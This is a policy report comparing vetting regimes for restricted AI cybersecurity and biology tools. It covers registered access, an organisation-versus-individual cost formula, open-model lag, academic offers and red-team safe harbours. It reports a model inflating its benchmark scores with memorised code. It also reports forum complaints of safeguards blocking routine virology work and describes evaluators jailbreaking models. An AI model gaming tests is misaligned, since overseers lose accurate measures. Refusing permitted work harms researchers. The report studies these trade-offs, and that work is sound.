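In the systems above, a researcher with five projects may have to prove the same things five times. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international body that sets standards for sharing genomic data, has developed an alternative that ties the proof to the researcher, who can reuse it across projects.

Dyke and colleagues (2016) set out the basic idea of registered access in the *European Journal of Human Genetics*. It falls between open data, which anyone can download, and controlled data, for which a committee reviews every project. Researchers log in with a verified identity, attest that they are genuine researchers and accept standard terms, and then receive access to every dataset in the registered-access category. Skipping project review saves a great deal of time, but the data holder loses the chance to spot a bad project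 in advance, so the method suits data of moderate sensitivity.

The Alliance's passport, which Voisin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Cell Genomics*, records such facts in a standard digital format. A passport is a bundle of "visas", each an electronic statement about one person. A visa may record that Dr Silva works at a certain university, has accepted certain terms, counts as a genuine researcher, or has permission to use a certain dataset. The issuer signs each visa digitally, so a database can confirm that nobody has altered it. Each visa also has an expiry date, since people change jobs.

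A visa can record what kind of source backs its statement: the researcher, a colleague, an institution's signing official, a committee that controls data, or a computer system. The format therefore doesn't require an institution. ELIXIR, a European network of life-science databases, allowed an established researcher to vouch for someone whose university hadn't confirmed their status. This helps trainees, whom a university's records may list only as students. It could also help independent researchers if they know someone willing to take the risk of vouching for them.

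A passport doesn't guarantee access, because each database chooses whose visas to accept. One that holds sensitive records can require a statement from an institution and reject one from a colleague. In practice, many require an institution to be involved. The NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health and genetic data from a large group of Americans, approves people instead of projects. Once researchers have verified their identity and completed training, they can start new studies without a fresh review, but their institution must first have signed an agreement with the programme. A retired geneticist may therefore be unable to register, even though a student with a far weaker record can do so in their own name if their university participates.

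If an issuer is careless, every database that trusts its visas may admit the same wrong person. A visa can also go out of date before it expires, for example when a university dismisses someone on Monday but the statement of employment runs until Friday. No central body publishes a count of refusals or misuse across the systems that use passports, so there is no figure to compare with the 18 people refused access to select agents.

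### Where the comparison breaks down

A regulator loses control of a pathogen when someone carries a vial out of the building, and a downloaded genome can be copied indefinitely. An AI model stays on the provider's servers, so if OpenAI or Anthropic admits the wrong person, it can close the account within minutes. This makes some mistakes less harmful than they would be in a pathogen laboratory. But the provider can't take back answers the model has already given, so remote access offers much less protection when a single answer, such as a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, is enough to do the damage.

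AI providers can also record every request and search the day's prompts for signs of misuse, whereas a laboratory may discover a missing vial only when somebody checks the inventory. Some of the older systems are moving towards this kind of monitoring. Where an EU regulator requires a secure environment for platform data, the operator must give each researcher a unique identity and log their access. In France, the committee that handles about 750 requests a year for confidential government data is considering broader permissions combined with continuous checks on use, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*.

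Good logs reduce the need for a supervisor to watch what someone does with a model. They don't show what happens in the laboratory afterwards, or whether a researcher's account of the project is true. They also don't cover customers with zero data retention.

The third difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies. They can't search criminal records as the FBI does, and they have no inspectors with legal powers to enter a laboratory. Someone refused access to select agents can appeal, and a researcher whom X turned away could go to court under the Digital Services Act, but no comparable law gives anyone a right to use GPT-Rosalind or Claude Mythos.

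Private companies can move faster, however. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cybersecurity tier in two days, compared with 80 working days under Article 40. AI providers also have different incentives from X, which had little to gain from giving free data to people who might criticise it. They sell access, so they lose revenue when they reject an honest customer. That should make them more willing to admit people, up to the point where one well-publicised misuse would cost them more than the subscriptions are worth.

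The select agent system also covers far fewer people than an AI provider might have to. It has fewer than 9,000 people in 230 institutions, and inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, while Anthropic foresees hundreds of thousands of potential users for advanced security tools. Nobody could inspect that many sites or fingerprint that many people, so a provider that wanted the same assurance would have to keep its programme very small or get the assurance in some other way.

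## Weighing organisation-only access against individual access

A provider that can't vet hundreds of thousands of users can ask their employers to do some of the vetting. Requiring an organisation keeps out some people who mean harm, but also every honest person without an organisation that can apply for them. In the worked example below, the requirement keeps out one more harmful applicant and about 2,500 more honest ones. That makes sense only if a single harmful user could do a great deal of damage.

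### What an organisation adds

The most concrete argument for organisation-only access is that a provider can hold an organisation liable. OpenAI's biology form requires the institution to cover certain claims against OpenAI, and a university can pay damages that a doctoral student couldn't. *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for customer checks on biological AI tools, makes a broader case for "accountability through consequences", arguing that traceable use and enforceable penalties give people a lasting reason to act responsibly, while automated filters with many false alarms are poorly suited to biology. But penalties also deter named individuals, who can lose a career or go to prison. Damages can't reverse an outbreak, and a small company may be no more able to pay them than a student.

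Employers also know their staff. OpenAI says the information it collects about biology applicants helps it distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users from actors without a legitimate scientific need". An employer has usually interviewed the applicant, checked references and seen their work, which a provider can't do for thousands of strangers. But the employer was filling a job and may never have considered whether this person should be able to write exploits. Vetting can also fail badly, as the Army's handling of Bruce Ivins showed.

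Once a researcher has access, a supervisor who knows the project may notice unrelated requests. But the provider's software will probably scan more of the logs than a busy professor would read, and it can also scan those of researchers who apply as individuals.

The last argument is that reviewing organisations takes less work than reviewing individuals. Anthropic takes one application per organisation and lets administrators assign the seats. Suppose 7,000 people work in teams of 40, and the provider's reviewers have 1,000 hours. They could spend almost six hours on each of the 175 organisations, but under nine minutes on each person. In April 2026, OpenAI moved to automate more of the work, writing that it wanted to expand access using evidence and signals of trust "rather than relying on manual decisions". But software can't easily tell whether a project exists. An affiliation rule doesn't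 always save work either, since EU regulators still examine each request for platform data closely.

### What individual access adds

A provider knows the name of everyone it admits under individual access, but under organisation-level access it may have seen only one passport for a team of 40. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem with customers who reach its models through another company's platform. It wrote that it may know less about "the user, the environment, or the purpose of the request" in those cases, and may limit access as a result. A provider could ask every member of an approved team for ID, but this would take longer and put more people's documents at risk of a leak.

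Individual access also doesn't depend on how careful an employer is. TechRadar's *The waitlist is not the control* warns that an officially restricted tool can still have many users if support staff, contractors and partner companies have ways into it. Outsiders reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview partly through a contractor. An independent researcher has no contractors but also no security department, so if the provider's check fails, nobody else is likely to stop that person.

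The strongest argument for individual access is that many capable people have no qualifying employer. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that much of the world's critical infrastructure depends on open-source maintainers' code, but that advanced security tools have been "a luxury reserved for organizations with large budgets and dedicated teams".

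*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better AI tools than attackers, says that defenders fall behind if providers deny them access, because attackers can still steal a model, build one or use an open one. The report calls this an "offensive overhang".

A defender of organisation-only access could reply that an organisation can help people it doesn't employ. The Linux Foundation presents Glasswing as a way to bring these tools to maintainers, many of whom have a different employer or none. This helps people whose projects already have a sponsor, but it does less for a student who has just found a flaw in an obscure router, because no foundation has a reason to sponsor the student in advance.

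OpenAI has not fully followed its own argument against restricting such systems to a limited group of approved partners. It made that argument in its April action plan, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, but in May it limited the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. Daybreak Red is closed to individuals and Anthropic's lowest tier is open to them, so the two companies' rules are now more alike than their April statements suggested.

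### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people want access and 10 of them mean harm. Suppose also that eight of those 10, and 3,000 of the 9,990 honest applicants, don't belong to a qualifying organisation. These numbers are all assumptions, because no provider has published real ones.

With individual checks, the provider examines each applicant, catching 80% of the harmful ones and refusing 5% of the honest ones. With organisation-only access, it turns away every applicant without an organisation, and employers catch half of the harmful applicants who remain.

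| | Individual checks | Organisations only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants admitted | 2 | 1 |
| Honest applicants refused | About 500 | 3,000 |

Organisation-only access therefore stops one more harmful person than individual access does, but it also refuses about 2,500 more honest people. It is better only if that one person would do more harm than the honest people would do good.

If access is worth $1,000 a year to the average honest user and the people they protect, the benefits and harms break even at $2.5 million of harm per misuser. A serious ransomware attack can cost more than that. If access is worth $10,000, the break-even point rises to $25 million, which fewer attacks would exceed.

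These amounts should include only the difference that access makes. Researchers and criminals who are refused access can still use the public model or work by hand. People who already write good exploits may gain little from a model, whatever their intentions.

### The general formula

The same calculation works for any set of assumptions:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
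| M | Number of harmful applicants | 10 |
| H | Number of honest applicants | 9,990 |
| u | Share of harmful applicants without a qualifying organisation | 0.8 |
| v | Share of honest applicants without a qualifying organisation | 0.3 |
| c | Share of harmful applicants that individual checks catch | 0.8 |
| r | Share of honest applicants that individual checks refuse | 0.05 |
| e | Share of harmful people inside organisations that employers catch | 0.5 |

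Individual checks admit M(1 − c) harmful people and refuse Hr honest ones. Organisation-only access admits M(1 − u)(1 − e) harmful people and refuses Hv honest ones. If D is the average harm that one misuser does and B is the average good that one honest user does, organisation-only access is better when:

D / B > H(v − r) / (M[(1 − c) − (1 − u)(1 − e)])

In the example, the numerator is about 2,500 and the denominator, the number of extra misusers that organisation-only access keeps out, is 1. If the denominator is zero or negative, the formula no longer applies, because the provider would be refusing more honest people without admitting fewer misusers.

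Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Harmful admitted: individual checks / organisations only | Honest users whose good one misuser's harm must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 1 | About 2,500 |
| Individual checks catch only 50% | 5 / 1 | About 620 |
| Individual checks catch 90% | 1 / 1 | No gain from requiring an organisation |
| Employers catch everyone | 2 / 0 | About 1,250 |
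| Employers catch nobody | 2 / 2 | No gain from requiring an organisation |
| Five of the 10 harmful people have an organisation, instead of two | 2 / 2.5 | No gain; more misusers get in |
| 100 harmful applicants instead of 10 | 20 / 10 | About 250 |
| Only 1,000 honest people lack an organisation | 2 / 1 | About 500 |
| 5,000 honest people lack an organisation | 2 / 1 | About 4,500 |

The result depends heavily on how well providers and employers catch bad actors, which nobody has measured. If individual checks catch 90% of bad actors instead of 80%, requiring an organisation no longer has an advantage. If they catch only 50%, the advantage is four times as large as at 80%.

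The example also assumes that harmful people don't adapt to the rules. One of the eight who lack an organisation could set up a company and apply in its name. If the provider didn't detect this, organisation-only access would admit two misusers, the same number as individual checks. Anthropic's small-firm route makes this harder by requiring a year of registration and recent client work. An attacker could wait a year, but would still have to do real work for a client or forge evidence of it.

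The number of honest people without an organisation is also easy to underestimate. It should include a postdoc whose university won't sign an indemnity and a student whose administrator doesn't answer emails. If there are another 2,000 people like them, organisation-only access excludes 5,000, as in the last row of the table.

The provider may also reject legitimate organisations by mistake. If this shuts out 5% of the honest people inside organisations, it adds about 350 refusals and raises the break-even point from 2,500 to about 2,850.

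A provider can also accept organisations and check everyone else individually, as both companies do in their lowest cybersecurity tiers. Under the original assumptions, this would admit an average of 2.6 misusers, one through an organisation and 1.6 as individuals. It would refuse only 150 honest people. Organisation-only access is better than this mixed system if one misuser does more harm than about 1,800 honest users do good.

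### Why the answer differs by tier and field

*Asymmetry by Design* recommends tightening access as a model becomes more capable. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, check and monitor customers more closely for medium-risk ones, and limit the most dangerous ones to a few selected defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) similarly says that access should be broad but "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

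At the lowest tier, one misuser gains fairly little, and many honest people need the help, such as a student who wants to understand a piece of malware. Even a high estimate of the harm would probably be less than what 2,500 such users contribute, so it makes sense to admit individuals.

At the highest tier, requiring users to belong to an organisation excludes very few honest people who could use the access. Hardly anyone without an organisation has permission to attack a power grid's control systems, and even a skilled independent researcher would need the grid operator's consent. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests that when almost nobody may use a model, its operator, perhaps a government, could share the benefits by running attack tests for other organisations.

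Writing exploits falls between these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI allow it only for organisations, but one of the example schemes in *Asymmetry by Design* would give many independent "white-hat" hackers monitored access to exploit generation to improve open-source software. The report dates from June 2025, before models like Mythos, so its authors might now consider the capability riskier. But their argument about honest researchers is also stronger now, because bug hunters lose more when they are denied a more capable tool.

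In biology, both sides of the formula favour organisation-only access more strongly. *Know Your Scientist* points out that most biological design tools have practical effects only after laboratory testing, which requires an institution or a formal collaboration, so relatively few honest users would lack one. If 600 honest users in the example lacked one, instead of 3,000, organisation-only access would refuse only about 100 more honest people than individual checks. Organisation-only access would then be better if one misuser did more harm than 100 honest users did good. A misuser who helped to start an epidemic would do many times more harm than that.

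This reasoning covers the riskiest biology, but much biological work carries little risk. For example, a tool that predicts how two ordinary proteins interact does not need sign-off from a university lawyer. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends matching access rules to a tool's risk. The requirements range from no checks for the safest tools to project documents and institutional oversight for the most dangerous.

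Biology also has a later check. Someone who wants to build a designed organism usually has to order DNA, and the company that makes it can check the customer and the sequence. If that check works, giving the wrong person access to a model does less harm, so a provider can admit more individuals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards in this field, finds gaps in this check. Customers can split an order into fragments or use AI to redesign a sequence so that screening misses it, and no binding rules require DNA companies to verify their customers. A model provider therefore can't rely on DNA companies to catch someone it admitted by mistake.

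### When one administrator's account fails

Organisation-level access also concentrates risk in a few accounts. If a thief has a 1% chance of taking over any given account in a year, an organisation with eight administrators has about a 7.7% chance of losing at least one administrator's account. The thief may then be able to grant access to their own login, or make requests under the name of someone else at the organisation. Someone who steals an independent researcher's account gets only that account.

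Counting exposed seats can overstate the danger. A single seat may be enough to write an exploit, so a thief with 75 seats isn't 75 times as dangerous as a thief with one. An organisation's account is more useful to a thief mainly because they can hide among many legitimate users and create several ways back in. In the worked example, one extra misuser who got in this way would cancel the safety advantage of organisation-only access.

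A recent attack on a cloud supplier shows how hard it can be to remove an intruder. In October, Microsoft described a campaign against customers of the software company ConnectWise and attributed it to a group aligned with the Chinese state. According to Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem*, the attackers compromised logins that ConnectWise's software used to reach its customers, then tried to enter the systems of more than 2,250 customers. Microsoft didn't say how many attempts succeeded. ConnectWise could cut its own connections, but it couldn't confirm whether the attackers had left new logins or permissions in each customer's system.

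If an intruder gains access through an organisation, the AI provider can suspend the whole organisation immediately, but its honest members lose access too. Before the provider restores access, the organisation has to find every login the intruder created, which may take weeks at a university with many loosely managed accounts.

benvanroo, in *The Mythos Paradox*, describes each of the 50 or more organisations that had access to Mythos as an attack surface, meaning a place where an attacker might get in. Thousands of independent researchers would also give attackers thousands of places to try, and few have anyone monitoring their laptops at night. OpenAI's requirement that individuals use a hardware key reduces this risk. The comparison therefore depends on how well each side protects its logins, and an organisation with weak administrator accounts could be more dangerous than the same number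 of separate users.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model has less effect once people can download an equally good open-weight one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how long open models take to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks.

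The best open model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on a 32-step network attack it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch used a different method, so comparing its figure with AISI's doesn't show whether the gap is still narrowing.

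The gap was shorter on one test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic had both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview attack known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. For this task, the restriction therefore kept attackers from a comparable tool for about four months.

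Other tests suggest a larger gap. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 realistic attack scenarios. The model refused none but completed only three at least once. In separate tests of its ability to find flaws, it had drawn on memorised code in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Its scores on public code may therefore overstate how well it finds new flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a US government analysis has found Chinese models consistently behind American ones since early 2025.

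A gap of several months is still useful. AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same capability without safeguards. If a company fixes a flaw in May, an attacker who gets a strong model in September can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. This supports keeping attackers out during those months, but also admitting as many honest defenders as possible, because a bug hunter who gets access in September has missed the months when it was most useful.

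Users also need to install fixes quickly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using this method doesn't need Daybreak Red or Claude Mythos, so no identity check at OpenAI or Anthropic would stop the attack.

Defenders who are refused access can also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. Open models therefore make a refusal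 less harmful to honest researchers, but don't give them a lead over attackers.

These figures don't apply to biology, since AISI tested only cybersecurity and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. A lead of several months would also help defenders less in biology, because a software company can sometimes ship a fix within days, while developing and making a vaccine usually takes much longer. For the most dangerous biology, a restriction is useful mainly while it keeps the capability away from people who would misuse it.

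### Who benefits commercially

Some critics think restriction also serves the providers' business. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that AI companies earn more by dealing directly with users than by selling models for others to build into products. It predicts that Anthropic will increasingly limit access to its API in the name of safety. It calls the fit between Anthropic's policies and its profits "the most beautiful coincidence in the world", though it accepts that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments.

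The admission rules favour large customers in some ways. Anthropic's higher cybersecurity tiers require an Enterprise plan or an API account. OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a security company with thousands of customers can easily show more of this ability than a doctoral student can. But there is a good safety reason for this preference, because one fix by a major software supplier protects everyone who uses its products. *Asymmetry by Design* also suggests giving priority to defenders whose work benefits others.

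Some facts also fit the commercial explanation poorly. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, and a provider loses subscriptions when it refuses honest individuals. OpenAI's argument for wider access suits its business too, because it can sell to the researchers whom Anthropic turns away. Similarly, Anthropic's warnings about GLM-5.3 may be correct, but they concern a competitor that gives its model away.

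Motives are hard to prove, so examining how providers choose users is more useful. NTI recommends "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for deciding which users are legitimate. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of their criteria, but neither publishes how often it refuses small laboratories compared with large companies. Those figures would show whether an applicant's size affects its chances when the work and the security controls are the same.

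## What independent academics and trainees can obtain

In early December 2026, a security researcher could get looser safeguards in their own name, though only at the lowest tier. A biologist generally needed an institution to apply. Anthropic and OpenAI also give many academics free use of their public models, but these offers don't loosen the safeguards, so a student with a free account may still be unable to get an answer about the virus they study.

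### Five researchers under the December rules

The table follows five hypothetical people. "Public models" means the models anyone can use, with their ordinary safeguards.

| Researcher | Cybersecurity | Biology | Free or subsidised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security researcher with no affiliation | Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, in their own name | Public models | Perhaps Anthropic's research credits, or OpenAI's Daybreak credits if they maintain open-source software |
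| Doctoral student whose PI has a verified Claude plan | The same two tiers; the PI can also seek Defense Access for the whole group | Public models, unless the university joins a biology programme | A Claude seat |
| Doctoral student whose PI hasn't applied | The same two tiers, in their own name | Public models, unless the university joins a biology programme | A ChatGPT seat, if an eligible researcher invites them |
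| Biologist between posts | Little use for it | Public models | Perhaps Anthropic's research credits |
| Student at a small institution outside the United States | The same two tiers, in countries where the providers offer them | Public models, unless the institution applies and is accepted | A Claude seat, if the PI applies and the plan covers the country |

The security researcher is in the best position of the five. Since September, even the public model Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. The researcher mainly lacks help with developing exploits, which Fable 5.1 won't provide and both companies reserve for organisations.

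The second student's PI passed a check for a discount. Anthropic confirmed that the PI leads a group at a university, but didn't examine whether the group should have looser safeguards. If the student analyses malware, the PI can apply separately for Defense Access. If the student works on biological viruses, the discounted plan doesn't change which questions the safeguards block.

The third student has to pay, but is otherwise not much worse off. A security student can buy a subscription and apply to both companies as an individual. A biology student gets the same answers as the second student. For a biologist, it matters far more whether the university has joined a biology programme than whether the PI has opened a free plan.

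The biologist between posts may be more skilled than either student, but has no institution to apply to a biology programme on their behalf. They can still use public models and open-source biology software. An honorary or visiting post might solve this if the host agreed to include them in its application.

For the student abroad, much depends on the institution's administration. Some researchers seem to think the rules are stricter than they are. On OpenAI's user forum, csernab wrote in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* that trusted access for biology seemed to exist only in the United States. In another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a self-described virologist in Taiwan wrote that their university had no institutional account to apply with. OpenAI's form for biology research lists neither requirement and accepts applicants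 without an account number. The confusion may come from GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offered only to US customers until September.

The virologist's university would still have to sign OpenAI's terms, including the indemnity. A small university may never have negotiated with an AI company. The Australian National University, a large institution, already has a partnership with Anthropic and is building Claude into new computing courses (ANU, 2026). Its students have staff who know whom to contact at Anthropic, although the partnership provides research credits, not looser safeguards.

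### Free seats and research credits

On 27 August 2026 Anthropic began offering 10,000 scientists free or discounted use of Claude for a year. The *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to principal investigators (PIs) "or equivalent" at accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes, in fields such as natural science, mathematics and engineering. Anthropic reviews most applications within seven business days. The PI can then invite postdocs, students and other researchers, up to 25 seats in all.

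A standard seat is free, and a premium seat with five times the usage costs $15 a month. Each standard seat also adds $20 a month to the group's shared API credit, and each premium seat adds $100. Anthropic caps this credit at $500 a month, which a group reaches with 25 standard seats or five premium ones.

The main offers for academics differ in who can apply:

| Offer | Who can apply | What it provides |
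|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan for scientists | PIs or equivalent | Up to 25 free or discounted seats for 12 months |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Any researcher, according to the August announcement | Up to $50,000 in credits per project |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Research faculty and postdocs | Three free seats for up to 12 months |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Researchers with an affiliation, and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in API credits for studying AI's risks and effects |

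None of these offers gives access to restricted biology capabilities. Anthropic said this about its own offers when it announced the plan, and OpenAI's two offers cover ordinary ChatGPT seats and publicly available models.

The application process for AI for Science credits comes closest to a check of the research itself. Under the programme's rules of 25 August, Anthropic puts every application through a biosecurity assessment to make sure that the project wouldn't speed up harmful work. A virologist could pass this assessment, win $50,000 in credits and still find that Claude blocks the project's central question, because Anthropic would treat the project's prompts like those of a user it had never assessed.

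It is unclear whether someone without an institution can get these credits. Anthropic's August announcement opened the programme to any researcher, and the rules don't require an affiliation. But under those rules the credits go to the account of "the organization identified in your application", and an older Anthropic help page describes the programme as for researchers attached to research institutions. Applying takes little effort, so an independent researcher may as well try. The rules also exclude legal residents of several countries, including China, Iran, Russia and Cuba.

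A university may add its own limits. The University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* tells its researchers not to put export-controlled material into Claude unless the university has reviewed their setup. A student who has a free seat and the right safeguards may still need campus IT's permission to use a particular dataset.

### Dependence on the principal investigator

#### Who may apply

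A doctoral student can't open Anthropic's plan for scientists, even for a single seat. A postdoc usually can't either, though one who leads a group on an independent fellowship might count as the "equivalent" of a principal investigator. Anthropic doesn't define "equivalent" and reserves the right to decide who qualifies.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is more generous to postdocs. They can apply in their own names if they have published relevant research in the past three years, although OpenAI doesn't approve everyone who meets the criteria. An approved postdoc can invite two collaborators from any academic institution, including a student in another laboratory whose own supervisor isn't interested. OpenAI plans to reach 100,000 researchers, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, so these invitations could become fairly common.

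These rules make sense for a discount. A laboratory has one PI and many students, so verifying the PI is quicker, and the PI is likely to stay longer. But a PI may ignore the offer for reasons unrelated to the student, such as a dislike of AI or a full inbox. The student then has no formal refusal to appeal.

#### Who loses access on leaving

A student with Defense Access on a personal account keeps it after graduating, provided they still meet the conditions, but a seat on a team plan belongs to the group. The terms of Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) let a principal investigator add members of the laboratory. They also allow Anthropic to end the discount or close the account if a group adds ineligible people to get more discounted seats. A supervisor who keeps a former student on the plan could therefore put everyone else's access at risk.

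Students can lose access to a model before peer review ends. Suppose a student submits a paper in June, graduates in July, and receives the reviewers' comments in October. If the reviewers want the analysis run again, the student may no longer have access to the model or the conversation history. Students should save their prompts, the model's answers and the exact name of the model before they leave.

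If a PI moves to a company, the whole group may no longer qualify, and Anthropic can return it to the standard price. The terms forbid transferring the offer and don't cover what happens when a PI moves to another university. Even if the PI stays, the group gets the promotional price for only 12 months, while a doctorate takes several years.

The restricted programmes are designed to end access quickly. OpenAI's *Life sciences access*, the application page for its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, requires organisations to admit only people with "a defined, approved need" and to revoke access promptly. A postdoc moving between two laboratories that both use the model would have to stop using it at the first and wait for approval at the second. Prompt revocation protects against former staff keeping working logins, but the wait affects trainees most, because they change jobs more often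 than professors.

#### Whether trainees can pursue their own questions

Trainees on an ordinary free seat can ask about anything the usual safeguards allow. Neither offer requires a PI to approve each topic. This gives a student some freedom to explore an unusual idea, and they may be able to use a general model to find out in an afternoon whether it has been tried before.

The restricted biology programmes are less flexible. Under OpenAI's terms, a student whose idea falls outside the approved application needs the university to report a change. In practice the student has to convince the PI and then an administrator. The PI may reasonably refuse to reopen an agreement for a side project that might come to nothing. These rules probably discourage early, speculative work by junior researchers more than any other kind, although nobody has counted the projects affected.

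Research credits are partly an exception. A student can be the named applicant for AI for Science but must have any consent the university requires, and the credits go to the organisation's account. The student should agree with the PI beforehand on who controls them.

### Effects on research and training

Most of the available evidence consists of complaints. In the forum thread that the Taiwanese virologist joined, several people describe ordinary work that OpenAI's safeguards interrupted. The virologist had asked whether cells infected with an enterovirus become more or less acidic while the virus multiplies, and suspected the words "virus" and "replication" had triggered the block. Another academic left the coding tool Codex running overnight before a deadline in August and returned to find a warning instead of results. Someone else was interrupted while trying to get a finished manuscript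 proofread.

A doctoral student in immunology in the United States wrote that the safeguards cut off about half of their work. The student's department pays for a personal OpenAI account, and members of the laboratory use a mixture of individual and business subscriptions. Programmes that admit only organisations fit this arrangement badly because the student's account is personal, even though an institution funds it.

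csernab reported blocks on debugging code, searching papers and summarising results, especially since OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The author of *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar experience with vaccine work and asks whether a model could infer that a user means well. It couldn't do so reliably, because users can make up the context they supply.

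These accounts are believable, and OpenAI admits that its safeguards hinder some beneficial research. But the accounts are a poor guide to how common the problem is. The posters are mostly anonymous, and nobody has checked their credentials. People whose questions went through had little reason to post. The complaints also span several models and months, and providers changed their filters during that time.

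Academics have publicly protested the loss of a public model at least once. Defense One (2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities, including Johns Hopkins, signed a letter asking the US government to restore Fable 5 in June, arguing that defenders needed it to fix flaws in networks. This shows that some academics valued the public model highly, but they weren't asking for individual access to restricted ones.

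#### Replication

Access tiers make it harder for other scientists to repeat a result. One group might design a protein with Claude Mythos 5.2. If an unverified group sends the same prompt to the public Fable 5.2, Opus 5 may answer instead. Opus 5 scored less than half as well as Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's test of scientific tasks, so the second group could fail to reproduce the result even though the first group made no mistake.

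Replication was already difficult before tiers existed. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), an article by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, cites an experiment in which researchers ran 480 data analyses with six models. Some runs led to different conclusions about the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero. Anthropic has since removed control of that setting from its newer models.

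Researchers can reduce the confusion by keeping better records. Claude labels each answer with the model that produced it, and users can set blocked conversations to pause instead of switching to another model, which keeps a group from mixing two models' answers by accident. IntuitionLabs also advises recording the model's exact name, the time and any switch. A journal could ask for these details along with the full answers. Readers without access could then check the reasoning, but they still couldn't test whether the model would give the same result again.

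#### What nobody has measured

There appears to be no published survey of how many students and postdocs have lost work because of these restrictions, or how much work they lost. The companies also do not publish how many trainees apply, how many they refuse, or how often safeguards interrupt professional biologists. It is therefore impossible to say whether the immunology student's experience is typical.

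The effect on training is even less clear. A security student who can't get help with exploits may learn the skill more slowly, or may learn it better from doing the work by hand. OpenAI's biology terms allow supervised teaching, so a university could in principle use the programme for a course. No published results compare students with and without such access.

The evidence on the other side is also incomplete, but it includes at least one number. IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of hazardous prompts in a benchmark by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A matching test would use several hundred routine questions from working virologists, toxicologists and immunologists, and count how many the safeguards blocked. This would cost little and would show whether the trade-off is bad for honest scientists.

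Both companies are well placed to collect such data. Anthropic requires recipients of its research credits to take part in surveys and interviews, and OpenAI may study how academics use their free seats. Neither programme's terms commit the company to publishing how often its safeguards interfered with users' work.

### Independent evaluation of AI models

Researchers who test AI models for safety often want to attack the safeguards to find out whether an ordinary user could get dangerous help. They can't test this on an account with looser safeguards, which is what a biologist would want. They need permission to try jailbreaks on a normal account without being banned or sued.

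*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies give this permission in two parts. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, as long as the researcher follows accepted rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it also protects the researcher's account from suspension. More than 100 people signed an open letter in support.

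The technical part is harder to run, because a company's software can't tell an evaluator's jailbreak from a criminal's. The paper suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers on the company's behalf, or that the company could review suspensions through a transparent appeal process. Outside approval is quicker for people with an institution, but an appeal process could also protect independent evaluators.

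A promise not to take legal action would, alone, help researchers less than it seems to, because a company is much more likely to suspend their accounts than to sue. Few companies would want the publicity of suing a doctoral student, whereas a suspension takes effect immediately and can end a study halfway through. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from closing an account, and it isn't clear whether it covers someone who persuades a chatbot to write something harmful.

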